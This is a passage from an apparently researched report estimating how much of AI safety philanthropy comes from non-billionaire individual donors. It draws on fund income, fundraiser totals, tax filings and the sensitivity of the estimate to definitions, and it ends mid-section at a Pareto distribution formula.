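Suppose a pledger gave $1,000 to the Risks and Resilience Fund in June 2026. The gift appears in Giving What We Can's pledge data and again in the total for its website. The fund then passes part of it to the Long-Term Future Fund, which records it as income and sends it through Lightcone Commons to a research group, which reports a grant. All or part of the $1,000 now appears in five places, and in three of them it appears to come from an institution.

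National platforms create the same problem. Many of them send money through evaluators such as GiveWell, so a list that included both would count it twice, according to a reply under *Historical EA funding data*. Donations to Rethink Priorities' new Cross-Cause Fund can also be counted more than once, because the fund pools them and divides them among other funds.

The simplest rule is to record a gift under the fund or charity the donor chose, in the year the donor paid, and to ignore later transfers. A website that only processes the payment gets no entry. Under this rule, the $1,000 counts once, as a 2026 gift to the Risks and Resilience Fund. Donor-advised funds are an exception, because their holders can still choose any cause.

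For each fund, let G be the money it received, T the part that came from other funds, I the part from institutions or billionaires, and a the share it spends on AI safety. What non-billionaire individuals gave to AI safety is then the sum over all funds of

a × (G − T − I)

The table applies this to 2025. Its low figure for Manifund assumes that individuals gave half of the $4.15 million, but that share is only a placeholder.

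| Fund or platform | Received, $ million | Donors | Mean gift | AI safety money from individuals, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | 1.5 | 2,171 | $691 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About 2 to 3.8 | Unknown | Unknown | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Manifund, without the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 4.15 | Unknown | Unknown | 2.1 to 4.15 |
| National platforms | 64 | Unknown | Unknown | 1.3 to 6.4 |
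| **Sum** | | | | **5.5 to 15.9** |

The upper end is probably too high, because some gifts on national platforms may have gone to the other funds in the table and T is unknown for them.

Giving What We Can has no row in the table because pledge data mostly describe gifts that other organisations also report. About $30 million passed through its website in 2025. If AI safety received the same share of that money as it did of gifts from people without a pledge, it received $3 million to $5 million, close to the combined income of the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Much of this may well be the same money, since Moore notes that EA Funds receives its donations mainly through Giving What We Can. A researcher could safely add only the pledge gifts that went straight to an AI safety charity, and the charity's own accounts should already include them.

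## What do charity fundraisers and tax filings show?

Charities record what they receive, so their figures don't depend on donors answering a survey or remembering their gifts correctly. In the winter of 2025–26, MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure raised about $3.3 million from donors in public fundraisers, excluding matching grants. US tax filings cover many more charities, but they usually don't show whether the money came from an engineer, a billionaire or a foundation.

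### Fundraisers since 2024

MIRI has published the most detail. Roughly 350 people gave it $1.8 million in December 2025, and MIRI reports that 155 of them had donated before. Those 155 gave 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors gave an average of about $3,500. The overall average was about $5,150, but only about 50 people gave around $5,000 or more, so most donors gave well below that. MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one person, which makes the overall average slightly too high.

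The $1.8 million includes some matching gifts from donors' employers, which the middle definition leaves out. MIRI doesn't give the amount, but it was probably less than $200,000, because employer matches were only part of the late additions that raised its first count by roughly that much. MIRI also suspects that falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 reduced its income, because cryptocurrency holders have given it a lot in boom years.

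Blake Borgeson, one of MIRI's larger donors, also helped fund SFF's 2024 round on computer hardware. A researcher who treated all SFF money as billionaires' money and all fundraiser money as individual giving would count Borgeson in both categories.

Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and rationality, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. By June 2026, Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised towards a $2 million goal. This total includes only gifts made through the donation website Every.org. Donors in Germany and Switzerland give through Effektiv Spenden instead, so their gifts may already be in the estimate for national platforms. Lightcone's previous drive, in late 2024, raised just over $2 million.

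Lightcone's forum and venue also serve purposes other than AI safety, so how much of its money counts as AI safety funding is a matter of judgment. Its donors are also hard to classify. Lightcone named gardens on its campus after someone who gave $150,000, which would be a mid-size gift. Vitalik Buterin and the billionaire Jed McCaleb have each either given to Lightcone or recommended it, so some of its private donations may belong in R, the money from all other philanthropic sources.

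PauseAI US organises protests and lobbies for an international treaty to pause the development of the most advanced AI. It raised about $100,000 through Manifund's website in a drive that began in November 2024. One supporter, Greg Colbourn, gave one bitcoin. Bitcoin traded at roughly $70,000 to $100,000 that month, so his gift probably made up most of the total.

Other appeals have raised much less. PauseAI US has raised $6,375 from nine supporters for software that helps people call their representatives. Its international sister organisation, PauseAI, raised €10,608 in 46 donations for volunteers' stipends in December 2025. There may be fewer than 46 donors, because one person can donate several times.

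| Fundraiser | Raised, without known matches | Donors | Largest known gift | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2025 | $1,802,437 | About 350 | Not published | $1.6 million from SFF |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, 2025–26 | $1,457,155 on Every.org | Not published | Not published | Up to $325,000 from SFF |
| PauseAI US, late 2024 | About $100,000 | Not published | One bitcoin | None announced |
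| PauseAI US, software appeal | $6,375 | 9 | Not published | None announced |
| PauseAI, December 2025 | €10,608 | 46 donations | Not published | From private donors, amount not published |

### Subtracting the matching grants

If a funder adds m dollars for every dollar that donors give, and the published total P includes the match, then donors gave

P / (1 + m)

This holds until the match reaches its limit. After that, the researcher can subtract the limit from the total. MIRI (2025) announced that SFF would match the first $1.6 million one for one. Donors passed that limit, so subtracting $1.6 million from the $3.4 million total leaves the $1.8 million that did not come from the match.

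Lightcone's match was much smaller, at 12.5 cents per dollar on up to $2.6 million in donations. Every.org's total of $1,457,155 probably excludes the match. Even if it includes the match, donors gave about $1.3 million ($1,457,155 / 1.125).

SFF's list of grants would be a less reliable source for the size of a match. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure* records an outright grant of $661,000 and a matching pledge of $650,000 for 2025, but the match Lightcone advertised to donors could reach at most half of that pledge.

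Some matching money should stay in x, the total from non-billionaire individuals, though. PauseAI says "generous donors" promised to match other people's gifts to its December appeal. If those donors are worth less than a billion dollars, their money belongs in x along with the gifts it matched.

A match can also change what other people give. MIRI received $582,427 on December 31, when donors were trying to secure the rest of SFF's money. Many would have given that day anyway, because it was the last day to make a gift they could deduct from their 2025 income. Others may have given to MIRI instead of another AI safety charity. If so, the match increased MIRI's income from individuals without increasing x.

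### What Form 990 reveals

Most sizable US charities file a public tax return called Form 990, which is one of the sources for Manifund's Trace database. The form combines gifts from individuals and grants from foundations into one total for contributions. Two attachments, Schedules A and B, contain more information about donors.

Schedule B lists large contributors. ICPAS's *Supplement*, a summary of the current form for accountants, says that most organisations must attach Schedule B or certify that they don't have to. The usual threshold is $5,000 from one contributor in a year. Charities that pass the public support test, explained below, can instead use 2% of the year's contributions if that is higher. For MIRI in 2024, the 2% threshold would be about $11,900. A charity using it with $30 million in contributions would list only donors who gave at least $600,000.

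The public copy of a charity's Schedule B normally omits donors' names, so it might show a $400,000 gift but not whether it came from a person or a foundation. Private foundations list their grants by recipient on a separate return, Form 990-PF. A researcher can match those grants to the anonymous amounts and remove them, but the remaining gifts may still include some that billionaires made directly.

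#### The public support test

Schedule A shows whether a charity depends too heavily on a few donors to count as a public charity. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2026), most charities that rely on donations must get at least a third of their support over five years from the general public, governments or other public charities. Some can qualify with as little as 10% if other facts show public backing.

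The charity first adds up its contributions, investment income and certain other income for the current year and the four before it. It then sets aside the part of each donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of this total, treating spouses, some other relatives and the companies they control as one donor. If C is all contributions, S is total support and g is what one donor gave over the five years, the public support percentage is

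(C − Σ max(0, g − 0.02 S)) / S

The sum leaves out governments and publicly supported charities, whose grants count in full. This matters a lot for AI safety because sponsors of donor-advised funds are usually publicly supported charities.

Suppose a charity received $50 million over five years, all of it in donations. The cap is 2% of that, or $1 million. If a billionaire gave $20 million, the charity sets aside $19 million and counts the other $1 million as public support. Suppose also that $20 million came from a donor-advised fund and $10 million from thousands of small donors. Public support is then

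$1 million + $20 million + $10 million = $31 million

or 62% of the total, although small donors gave only 20%. If the donor-advised fund belonged to the same billionaire, one person gave 80% of the money and the charity would still report 62% public support.

#### MIRI's return for 2024

MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports $18,068,990 in total support for 2020 to 2024, of which $16,327,484 was contributions and the rest was investment income. The cap on how much of each donor's giving counts as public support is 2% of total support, and was therefore about $361,380. MIRI excluded $4,378,600 in contributions above the cap, which left public support of $11,948,884, or 66.13% of total support.

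This does not mean that small donors gave two thirds of the money, because the first $361,380 from each donor who exceeded the cap also counts as public support. The return doesn't show how many such donors there were. If there were n of them, they gave $4,378,600 + n × $361,380 in total.

| Donors above the cap | What they gave, $ million | What everyone else gave, $ million | Everyone else's share of contributions |
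|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 71% |
| 5 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 62% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 51% |
| 20 | 11.6 | 4.7 | 29% |

"Everyone else" also includes publicly supported charities, so ordinary donors could have given much less than any of these figures. Non-billionaires as a whole could also have given more, because someone who gave $80,000 a year for five years would exceed the cap but still be a mid-size donor. Schedule A alone therefore cannot set useful limits on MIRI's share of x.

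MIRI's Schedule A also seems to leave out the anonymous $15.6 million gift of 2021, since it shows no more than $7.6 million in contributions for any of the five years. MIRI probably excluded the gift under a rule for "unusual grants", which are gifts so large and unexpected that they could make a charity lose its public status. Charities are supposed to list the amounts of such grants in Part VI of the schedule, but that part appears to be blank in MIRI's return, so this explanation is unconfirmed. If MIRI had included the gift, its public support would have been between 38% and 50%.

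The 66% also mostly reflects older gifts. Contributions in 2024 were $595,905 on this schedule, less than 4% of the five-year total, while the two years with the largest contributions made up 79%.

MIRI's audited accounts are more useful because they separate "contributions" from "grants and contracts". MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) puts contributions at $173,568 and grants at $422,338. If individuals made all the contributions and none of the grants, they supplied 29% of the total in 2024, up from 23% in 2023. But the two categories may not separate individuals from institutions exactly, since an accountant could record a gift from a donor-advised fund as a grant.

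The amounts also vary greatly from year to year. In December 2025, MIRI's donors gave more than ten times the contributions it recorded for all of 2024, when it ran no fundraiser. Using the 2024 accounts to estimate what individuals gave in 2025 would have missed most of the money.

### Charities and gifts that the filings miss

The $20 million from a donor-advised fund in the invented example would be just as hard to trace in practice, because the sponsor's tax return normally lists the grant and its recipient but not the person who recommended it. People with large holdings of shares or cryptocurrency have a tax reason to use these accounts, so the filings are least informative about the largest potential individual donors.

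Returns also come out late. MIRI signed its 2024 return on November 7, 2025, so a gift from January 2024 took 22 months to appear. On the same schedule, gifts from the December 2025 fundraiser would not appear until late 2026. The field's funding more than doubled in a year, so a delay this long makes the share out of date.

The IRS doesn't require charities to calculate a public support percentage for their first five tax years, and many AI safety organisations are younger than that. FAR.AI started in 2022, so if it gained charitable status that year, its first percentage would be in its return for 2027. Advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) never file Schedule A, because it applies only to 501(c)(3) charities.

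Some projects have no tax return of their own because another charity receives donations on their behalf, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. Manifund did this for PauseAI US in 2024, for a 5% fee, while PauseAI US waited for its own charitable status. Colbourn's bitcoin was legally a gift to Manifund, so it would be part of Manifund's contributions for that year. A researcher who added the PauseAI US fundraiser to Manifund's total would count it twice. Lightcone also sponsors projects and received about $1 million for them in 2025, so its next return could make Lightcone itself look better funded than it was.

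Organisations outside the United States generally don't file Form 990, and a university research group's finances are only a small part of the university's accounts. A $20,000 gift from an alumna to an AI safety lab at her old university would be almost impossible to find in any tax filing.

### Why these charities cannot stand for the field

Charities often ask the public for money because large funders have rejected them or stopped supporting them. According to its appeal, PauseAI US had done little fundraising before it unexpectedly received nothing from SFF's main round in 2024, which left it with only enough money to last until the end of the year. Several institutions that used to fund Lightcone have stopped or reduced their grants for political or institutional reasons. Charities that publish fundraiser totals therefore tend to get an unusually large share of their income from individuals.

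These charities are also small. The share for the whole field is an average of each charity's share, weighted by its income:

s = Σ (income of charity i / income of all charities) × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the fraction of charity i's philanthropic income that comes from non-billionaire individuals. A charity that receives $30 million counts 300 times as much as one that receives $100,000.

FAR.AI differs from the charities above because its principal supporters in 2025 were all institutions. The table combines FAR.AI's funding with the MIRI and Lightcone fundraisers and includes SFF's full grant to Lightcone. It is based on the assumptions that individuals gave nothing to FAR.AI and that all private donations to MIRI and Lightcone came from non-billionaires.

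| Charity | Income counted, $ million | From individuals, $ million | Individuals' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.40 | 1.80 | 53% |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2.77 | 1.46 | 53% |
| FAR.AI | 30.00 | 0 | 0% |
| **All three** | **36.17** | **3.26** | **9%** |

Individuals supply 9% of the money, based on the correct weighted average of the three shares. The simple average is 35%, and looking only at MIRI and Lightcone would give about half. Adding the $100,000 that PauseAI US raised, all of it from individuals, would increase the simple average to 51% and leave the weighted one at 9%.

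The 9% figure is still far too high for the field because the table omits most charities the size of FAR.AI. Coefficient Giving's latest grant to Redwood Research is worth about $35 million a year. If the table included one year of that grant, and Redwood received nothing from individuals, the weighted share would fall to less than 5%.

The assumption of zero for large charities may be too low, however. METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists $21.3 million for FLI. If individuals supplied just 1% of that combined revenue, they gave about $349,000, twice what MIRI recorded as contributions that year. Large charities have little reason to announce such sums, so a list of public fundraisers would miss them.

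Revenue is a rough weight because it includes investment income and sales. Contributions made up 39% of MIRI's revenue in 2024, and most of the rest came from investments. A careful calculation would use the contributions line of each tax return and exclude grants that one AI safety charity passes on to another.

The dollar totals from fundraisers are safer to use than the percentages. Subtracting employer matches and any gifts from billionaires from these totals gives a minimum for gifts made directly to charities. It would take $57 million in direct gifts to make the denominator of the share 10% larger than the total in funders' lists. MIRI and Lightcone raised $3.3 million, about 6% of that amount, and some of it arrived in 2026.

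## What share do these donors provide next to Coefficient Giving and SFF?

Individuals who are not billionaires probably gave about $41 million to AI safety in 2025, or 7% of all philanthropic funding for it. Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much. The 7% is a weak central estimate, with a range of 1.5% to 14%. More than half of the $41 million depends on a guess about who gives through three organizations that serve wealthy donors. Without those organizations, the total is about $17 million, or 3%.

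Estimates for earlier years use other methods. The numerator for 2019 comes from the EA Survey, and the figures for 2023 support only a minimum. Comparing the three years is therefore a poor way to tell whether the share has risen or fallen.

### 2019: survey figures against a total of $40 million

Ben Todd's *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) estimates that effective altruist donors spent $40 million on risks from AI in 2019, about 10% of the $416 million they gave to all causes. Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019 to smooth out multi-year grants. He then added part of a guessed $30 million a year from other donors to longtermist causes and to the effective altruism movement itself.

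The $40 million therefore includes some individual giving, though outsiders can't tell how much. If x is the amount that non-billionaires gave, their share is x / (x + $40 million) if the $40 million includes none of the money that the survey measures, and x / $40 million if it includes all of it. The table gives both results for the survey-based estimates of x.

| Estimate of x for 2019 | $ million | Share if the $40 million includes none of x | Share if it includes all of x |
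|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts that respondents reported | 0.42 | 1% | 1% |
| Scaled up to the whole movement | 5.9 | 13% | 15% |
| Using Moss's midpoint | 10.5 | 21% | 26% |
| Using Moss's upper bound | 18.9 | 32% | 47% |

The estimate in the first row is far too low, because only 21% of respondents told Rethink Priorities where any of their money went. The other rows are somewhat too high, because they include some money for other risks. If AI safety received three quarters of the money, the 13% share would fall to 10% and the 21% share to 16%.

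The guessed $30 million helps to test the higher rows. 80,000 Hours lists about $120 million for AI, biosecurity, other long-term risks and the movement itself. If donors other than Open Philanthropy divided their $30 million among these in the same proportions, they gave about $10 million to AI, a quarter of AI's total. That $10 million should include gifts from Jaan Tallinn, whom the middle definition leaves out. Moss's upper bound is nearly twice as large, and even the midpoint would leave none of the $10 million for Tallinn's giving. But Todd reached the $30 million by adding up known medium-sized donors and rounding up a bit, so it could easily miss several million dollars in small gifts.

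A headcount gives a similar answer. 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021) cites an estimate of 6,500 active effective altruists in 2019, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000. If each gave the survey's mean of $7,516 and 13.5% of the money went to long-term and AI charities, those charities received

6,500 × $7,516 × 0.135 ≈ $6.6 million

or between $4.8 million and $10.1 million across the interval. This is only a partial check, because the headcount also comes from EA Survey data.

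Even $5.9 million may be high. 80,000 Hours reports that the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund for movement-building had received $11.6 million between them. This seems to be the total since 2017, which would be $3 million to $4 million a year for both funds. If the Long-Term Future Fund got half, MIRI would have needed about $4 million from non-billionaires in 2019 for the fund and MIRI together to reach $5.9 million. That is more than twice what MIRI's donors gave in December 2025.

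These donors' share in 2019 seems to have been 10% to 20%, more likely in the lower half of that range. The result also depends on using an average of $40 million for Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy granted $63.2 million for AI risk in 2019 itself, and using that figure would reduce the 13% to less than 9%.

### Why Todd's 60–20–20 split does not carry over

80,000 Hours also breaks down all effective altruist giving, about $420 million a year. Roughly 60% came from Open Philanthropy, 20% from other GiveWell donors and 20% from everyone else. The last 20% is probably too high to use as ordinary donors' share of AI safety funding. It would give $113 million for 2025, well above even the high estimate below.

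This goes wrong because most of that last 20% went to other causes. Todd's notes put about $30 million into long-term causes and movement-building, $23 million into animal welfare, $5 million into global health and $1 million into climate change and mental health. GiveWell believes it influenced a further $20 million that it did not record. These add up to $79 million, close to 20% of the total. Only the $30 million for long-term causes and movement-building could have reached AI safety, and perhaps $10 million of it did.

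"Everyone else" is also not defined by wealth, so it would include a billionaire who gave outside Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. The split is old. It is based on about $260 million a year from Open Philanthropy, but Manifund notes that the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025.

The share is much smaller in Todd's table of money that donors had committed but not yet given. Medium-sized donors, Giving What We Can members and Founders Pledge members accounted for $1.8 billion of $46.1 billion, or 4%. Without the $16.5 billion that Todd attributed to the founders of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, they accounted for 6%. Their share of yearly giving was larger because the richest donors were spending their fortunes slowly. As the richest spend faster, that share should fall towards the share of committed money.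 These figures again cover all causes, and some Founders Pledge members may be billionaires.

### 2023: a minimum of about $2 million

In an overview of AI safety funding, McAleese guesses that Giving What We Can members give AI safety about $1 million a year and that individual donors give "probably at least $1 million per year". McAleese shows no calculation for the second guess, which follows a short list of famous gifts, such as Elon Musk's in 2015 and the cryptocurrency donations of 2021. The update for 2024 lists $1 million out of $111.2 million as "Other". If that row represented individual giving, the share would be 0.9%.

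It is unclear whether either guess covers direct donations to the Long-Term Future Fund. Donors gave that fund at least $1.75 million under Open Philanthropy's matching offer between late August and December 2023. Linch (2023), a manager of the fund, reported that donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million of this by September 13, and that some institutions were considering gifts. The $1.75 million should not include Tallinn's money, because Open Philanthropy would not match funders who gave more than about $20 million a year to the wider field.

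McAleese estimated that two thirds of the fund's grants concerned AI, which makes the AI part of these donations about $1.17 million. Adding it to both guesses gives $3.2 million. But Giving What We Can runs the website through which most people donate to the fund, so its members' $1 million may be part of the same money. Removing all of that $1 million leaves

$1 million + $1.17 million ≈ $2.2 million

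This is a rough minimum, since almost half of it is McAleese's guess. It leaves out donations made to the fund before the match. Linch expected the fund to receive about $720,000 over six months based on past trends, or $120,000 a month. If it received $120,000 a month from January to August, the minimum rises to $2.8 million.

The $2.2 million is 2.6% of the known 2023 total, which is $83 million plus $1 million in direct gifts that appear in no funder's list. Even if the $2.2 million were a firm minimum, the share could be lower than 2.6%, because the 2023 total is also a minimum. McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy in 2024 was little more than a third of the organisation's own figure. If the 2023 figure of $46 million is too low by the same factor, Open Philanthropy gave about $121 million that year, and the share falls to 1.4%.

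The actual share was probably higher than either. Giving What We Can's records for 2023 and 2024 suggest $3.5 million to $5.5 million a year for AI safety, several times McAleese's $1 million. If that range already covers the Long-Term Future Fund's donors, and the figure for other individuals stays at $1 million, these donors gave $4.5 million to $6.5 million a year. That is 5% to 7% of the smaller total and 3% to 4% of the larger one.

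### 2025: low, central and high estimates

The estimate for 2025 follows the middle definition. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Source | Low | Central | High | Assumption behind the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Most of its work concerned AI |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 | Income near the lower end of its range |
| Manifund, without AISTOF | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | Individuals gave three quarters |
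| National platforms | 1.3 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 4% of their money went to AI safety |
| MIRI's fundraiser | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Employers' matches were about $0.1 million |
| Lightcone's fundraiser | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Two thirds counts as AI safety money from non-billionaires in 2025 |
| Unseen gifts | 1.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | Slightly less than 1% of the total in funders' lists |
| **Subtotal** | **8.6** | **16.7** | **34.2** | |
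| AISTOF | 0 | 7.5 | 11.3 | Half of $15 million |
| Astralis Foundation | 0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | Half of about $10 million |
| Longview's private donors | 0 | 11.7 | 29.3 | One fifth of $58.5 million |
| **Total** | **8.6** | **40.9** | **82.3** | |

The first six rows use the money that the funds, platforms and charities reported receiving, or close substitutes. The central figures for the Long-Term Future Fund and the national platforms are below the middle of their ranges because some donors give to the funds through the platforms, and the higher figures would count their donations twice. Giving What We Can has no row, also to avoid double counting.

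Two of these sources will be poor guides to later years, because MIRI calls its 2025 drive the strongest in its history and the Emerging Challenges Fund is closing. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* reports more than 2,000 donors since August 2022, although Longview's annual report counted 2,171 in 2025 alone. Either nearly all of the fund's donors gave in 2025 or "more than 2,000" is imprecise, but the dollar amount is the same either way.

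The row for unseen gifts covers donations made directly to charities that publish no fundraiser total, including advocacy groups that lobby. It also covers grants from donor-advised funds and gifts from AI company employees. The high figure allows for the same $5 million plus one unpublished gift of $10 million, or ten of $1 million. A single $10 million donor would change the subtotal more than the combined uncertainty about MIRI, Lightcone and the Emerging Challenges Fund.

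The last three rows are mostly guesswork. The central estimate credits half of AISTOF's and Astralis's money to non-billionaires, but this is only a placeholder. The low estimate assumes that all their money came from billionaires and institutions, and the high estimate credits three quarters to non-billionaires. A lower fraction seems reasonable for Longview because of its high entry thresholds, so the central estimate uses one fifth and the high estimate uses half. Each additional tenth of Longview's private money credited to non-billionaires adds $5.9 million to their total and about one percentage point to their share.

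All three estimates count individuals' donations through Coefficient Giving as zero, because there is no public breakdown of its outside donors' money by wealth or cause.

To get the share, the denominator has to include money that funders' lists leave out. In the central case this is $20.3 million: all of Astralis's $10 million, the two fundraisers, the national platforms and the unseen gifts. The share is then

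$40.9 million / ($566 million + $20.3 million) ≈ 7.0%

The same calculation gives 1.5% for the low estimate and 13.7% for the high one. Without the three wealthy pools in the numerator, the central share is 2.8%.

The high estimate is less likely than the high figure in any single row, because it requires all ten rows to be near the top of their ranges. The low estimate is more plausible, since a few very rich people could supply nearly all the money in all three pools. The central subtotal of $16.7 million falls inside the range of $6.5 million to $30 million that comes from scaling up the 2019 survey. That range is too wide to confirm much, but a subtotal of $60 million would have fallen outside it.

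### Dollars and ratios

The next table shows each large funder's giving divided by that of non-billionaire individuals. A ratio below 1 means the individuals gave more. For 2025, the table counts only SFF's AI grants, about $29 million.

| Estimate | Individuals, $ million | Coefficient Giving, $ million | Ratio | SFF, $ million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, scaled-up survey | 5.9 | 63.2 | 11 | No figure | |
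| 2023, floor | 2.2 | 46 | 21 | 33, all causes | 15 |
| 2025, low | 8.6 | 409 | 48 | 29 | 3.4 |
| 2025, central without wealthy pools | 16.7 | 409 | 24 | 29 | 1.7 |
| 2025, central | 40.9 | 409 | 10 | 29 | 0.7 |
| 2025, high | 82.3 | 409 | 5 | 29 | 0.4 |

Coefficient Giving gives far more than non-billionaire individuals on every estimate. The comparison with SFF is much closer. Small donors and people giving through public funds gave less than SFF in 2025, but non-billionaires come out ahead if a modest part of the money from Longview, AISTOF and Astralis is counted as theirs. The names of the donors behind that money are mostly private, so it is unclear whether non-billionaires gave more than SFF.

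Coefficient Giving and SFF are also becoming harder to treat as separate sources. Manifund reports that Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of SFF's $63.13 million main round in 2026, and Dustin Moskovitz is paying $29.03 million. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving, so classifying the money by original source would group 46% of the round with Coefficient Giving's.

Coefficient Giving has said that AI safety philanthropy is concentrated in the funding it manages, and argues that other donors can correct its blind spots. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures. For these grantees, a dollar from another donor can bring in roughly another dollar from Good Ventures, so the outside dollar is worth more to them than a ten-to-one ratio would suggest.

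The field as a whole is far from that target. Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million in 2025, and all other donors supplied about $177 million. The other donors would have had to give more than twice as much to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to half.

### How much would each share require?

It is possible to test a claimed share without estimating x at all. If other sources give R, individuals reach a share s when they give

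x = s × R / (1 − s)

The table uses $566 million for 2025 and the forecast of $1.85 billion for 2026. It also divides the 2025 amounts by 7,400, which is how many active effective altruists 80,000 Hours estimated there were in 2020.

| Share | Needed in 2025, $ million | Per active effective altruist | Needed in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7 | $770 | 19 |
| 2% | 11.6 | $1,560 | 38 |
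| 5% | 29.8 | $4,030 | 97 |
| 10% | 62.9 | $8,500 | 206 |
| 20% | 141.5 | $19,100 | 463 |

These amounts are slightly too high, because the $566 million already includes some gifts from non-billionaires. Counting those gifts as non-billionaire giving instead would lower the amount needed for a 10% share in 2025 from $63 million to about $59 million.

These donors almost certainly provided at least 1% of funding in 2025. The low figures for three public funds and two fundraisers add up to $6.3 million, which is enough to reach 1% without counting any national platforms, pools of wealthy donors or unseen gifts. The donors probably provided at least 2%, since the central subtotal of $16.7 million is well above the amount required.

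Reaching a 5% share requires some money from wealthier people. Starting from the central subtotal, non-billionaires would have to supply about 15% of the $83.5 million that went through AISTOF, Astralis and Longview's private services. That seems quite plausible for organizations with many donors, some of whom give around $100,000. For a 10% share, they would have to supply about half, which is possible, but the published evidence isn't strong enough to show it. For a 20% share, they would have to supply all $83.5 million plus about $17 million in unseen gifts.

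The higher shares also look doubtful given how much each person would have to give. The average survey respondent gave $7,516 to all causes in 2019. For ordinary members of the movement to supply 10% of AI safety funding in 2025, each would have had to give more than that to AI safety alone. The movement may have grown since 2020, and people outside it also give, but a share that high would almost certainly depend on large gifts.

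For 2026, a total of $41 million would be about 2%. The total will probably be higher, because the wealthy pools are expected to grow. Applying the central fractions to Manifund's forecasts for AISTOF, Astralis and Longview, and leaving everything else unchanged, gives $127 million, or 7%. Using the more cautious forecasts for the large funders gives $71 million, or 5%. Both figures depend on new donors to these pools being about as rich as the existing ones. Reaching $206 million would probably take large gifts from employees of AI companies.

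## Why do the estimates vary so widely?

Estimates of the share differ mainly because researchers disagree about whose money counts as individual giving, and because a few donors give so much that missing one changes the total. Changing only the definition can move the share calculated from the same 2025 records from 1% to 15%.

### Changing one assumption at a time

In the central estimate for 2025, non-billionaires gave $40.9 million out of $586.3 million, or 7.0%. Each calculation below changes only one assumption.

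The wealth line matters mostly because of Jaan Tallinn. SFF's $35 million is about 6% of the $566 million in funders' lists, and treating Tallinn as a non-billionaire would move all of it into individual giving:

($40.9 million + $35 million) / $586.3 million ≈ 12.9%

A researcher could make this change by accident by relying on the outdated $900 million estimate of his fortune, which Fortune (2020) repeated.

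Classifying money by the last channel it passes through changes the share the most. In the central estimate, only the gifts to MIRI's and Lightcone's fundraisers and the unseen gifts go straight from a person to a charity. These total $7.7 million, so counting only them lowers the share to 1.3%. If Longview's private donors take its advice but pay charities themselves, their $11.7 million also counts as individual giving, and the share is 3.3%.

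Estimates of individual giving to American charity as a whole show a similar gap. *“B” is for “Big Gifts”* (Duquette, Kanter and Karol, 2026) analysed the confidential version of Schedule B, which names each charity's large donors. Individuals directly gave $34.6 billion of the roughly $474 billion in major gifts in 2023, or 7%. Giving USA, an annual estimate of American giving, puts individual giving at $374 billion, about two thirds of its total. Giving through intermediaries explains only part of this difference, because Schedule B also includes government grants and leaves out small gifts and most gifts to churches.

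A narrower definition of AI safety raises individual donors' share if the researcher applies it only to the largest funder. Replacing Coefficient Giving's $409 million with its $157 million in technical grants gives a share of 12.2%. But individuals also fund policy work and advocacy, and if only half of their money went to technical research, the share would fall back to 6.5%. A broader definition changes the share less. Adding McAleese's highest estimate for academic research, $64 million a year, gives 6.3%.

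Company and government spending has no reliable total. Including the crude estimate for Anthropic alone, $190 million to $780 million a year, would lower the share to between 5.3% and 3.0%, though that estimate uses the company's headcount from late 2026. Manifund lists much smaller sums, including a year of NVIDIA's computing power ($50 million), the British Alignment Project (about $36 million), a $5 million research fund from the company Mercor, and perhaps $5 million a year from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Including these four sums, but not the Anthropic estimate, gives a share of 6.0%.

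The year in which a researcher counts multi-year grants has a modest effect on the estimate. If Coefficient Giving paid out $91 million less in 2025 than it committed, counting payments gives a share of 8.3%. The timing of any single grant hardly matters. For example, spreading BlueDot's $25.6 million evenly over its three years gives 7.2%.

The table ranks these assumptions by their largest effect. It also includes two unknowns: who gave the money in the three pools for wealthy donors, and how much individuals gave without leaving a public record.

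| Assumption changed | New share | Largest change from 7.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Classify money by its last channel | 1.3% | 5.3 times lower |
| Credit none or all of AISTOF, Astralis and Longview's private money to non-billionaires | 2.8% or 17.1% | 2.4 times lower or higher |
| Add Anthropic's safety spending | 3.0% to 5.3% | 2.3 times lower |
| Count Tallinn as a non-billionaire | 12.9% | 1.9 times higher |
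| Count only Coefficient Giving's technical grants | 12.2% | 1.8 times higher |
| Put unseen gifts at $1 million or $15 million | 6.3% or 8.5% | 1.2 times higher |
| Count Coefficient Giving's payments instead of commitments | 8.3% | 1.2 times higher |

Assumptions can also combine, so two researchers who agree about every gift could still report shares that differ by a factor of fifteen. One who counted Tallinn and used payments would report 15.3%, while one who used the last channel and added $190 million of company spending would report 1.0%.

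### Why one donor can change the answer

Gifts roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the proportion of donors who give more than x falls as a power of x:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^a

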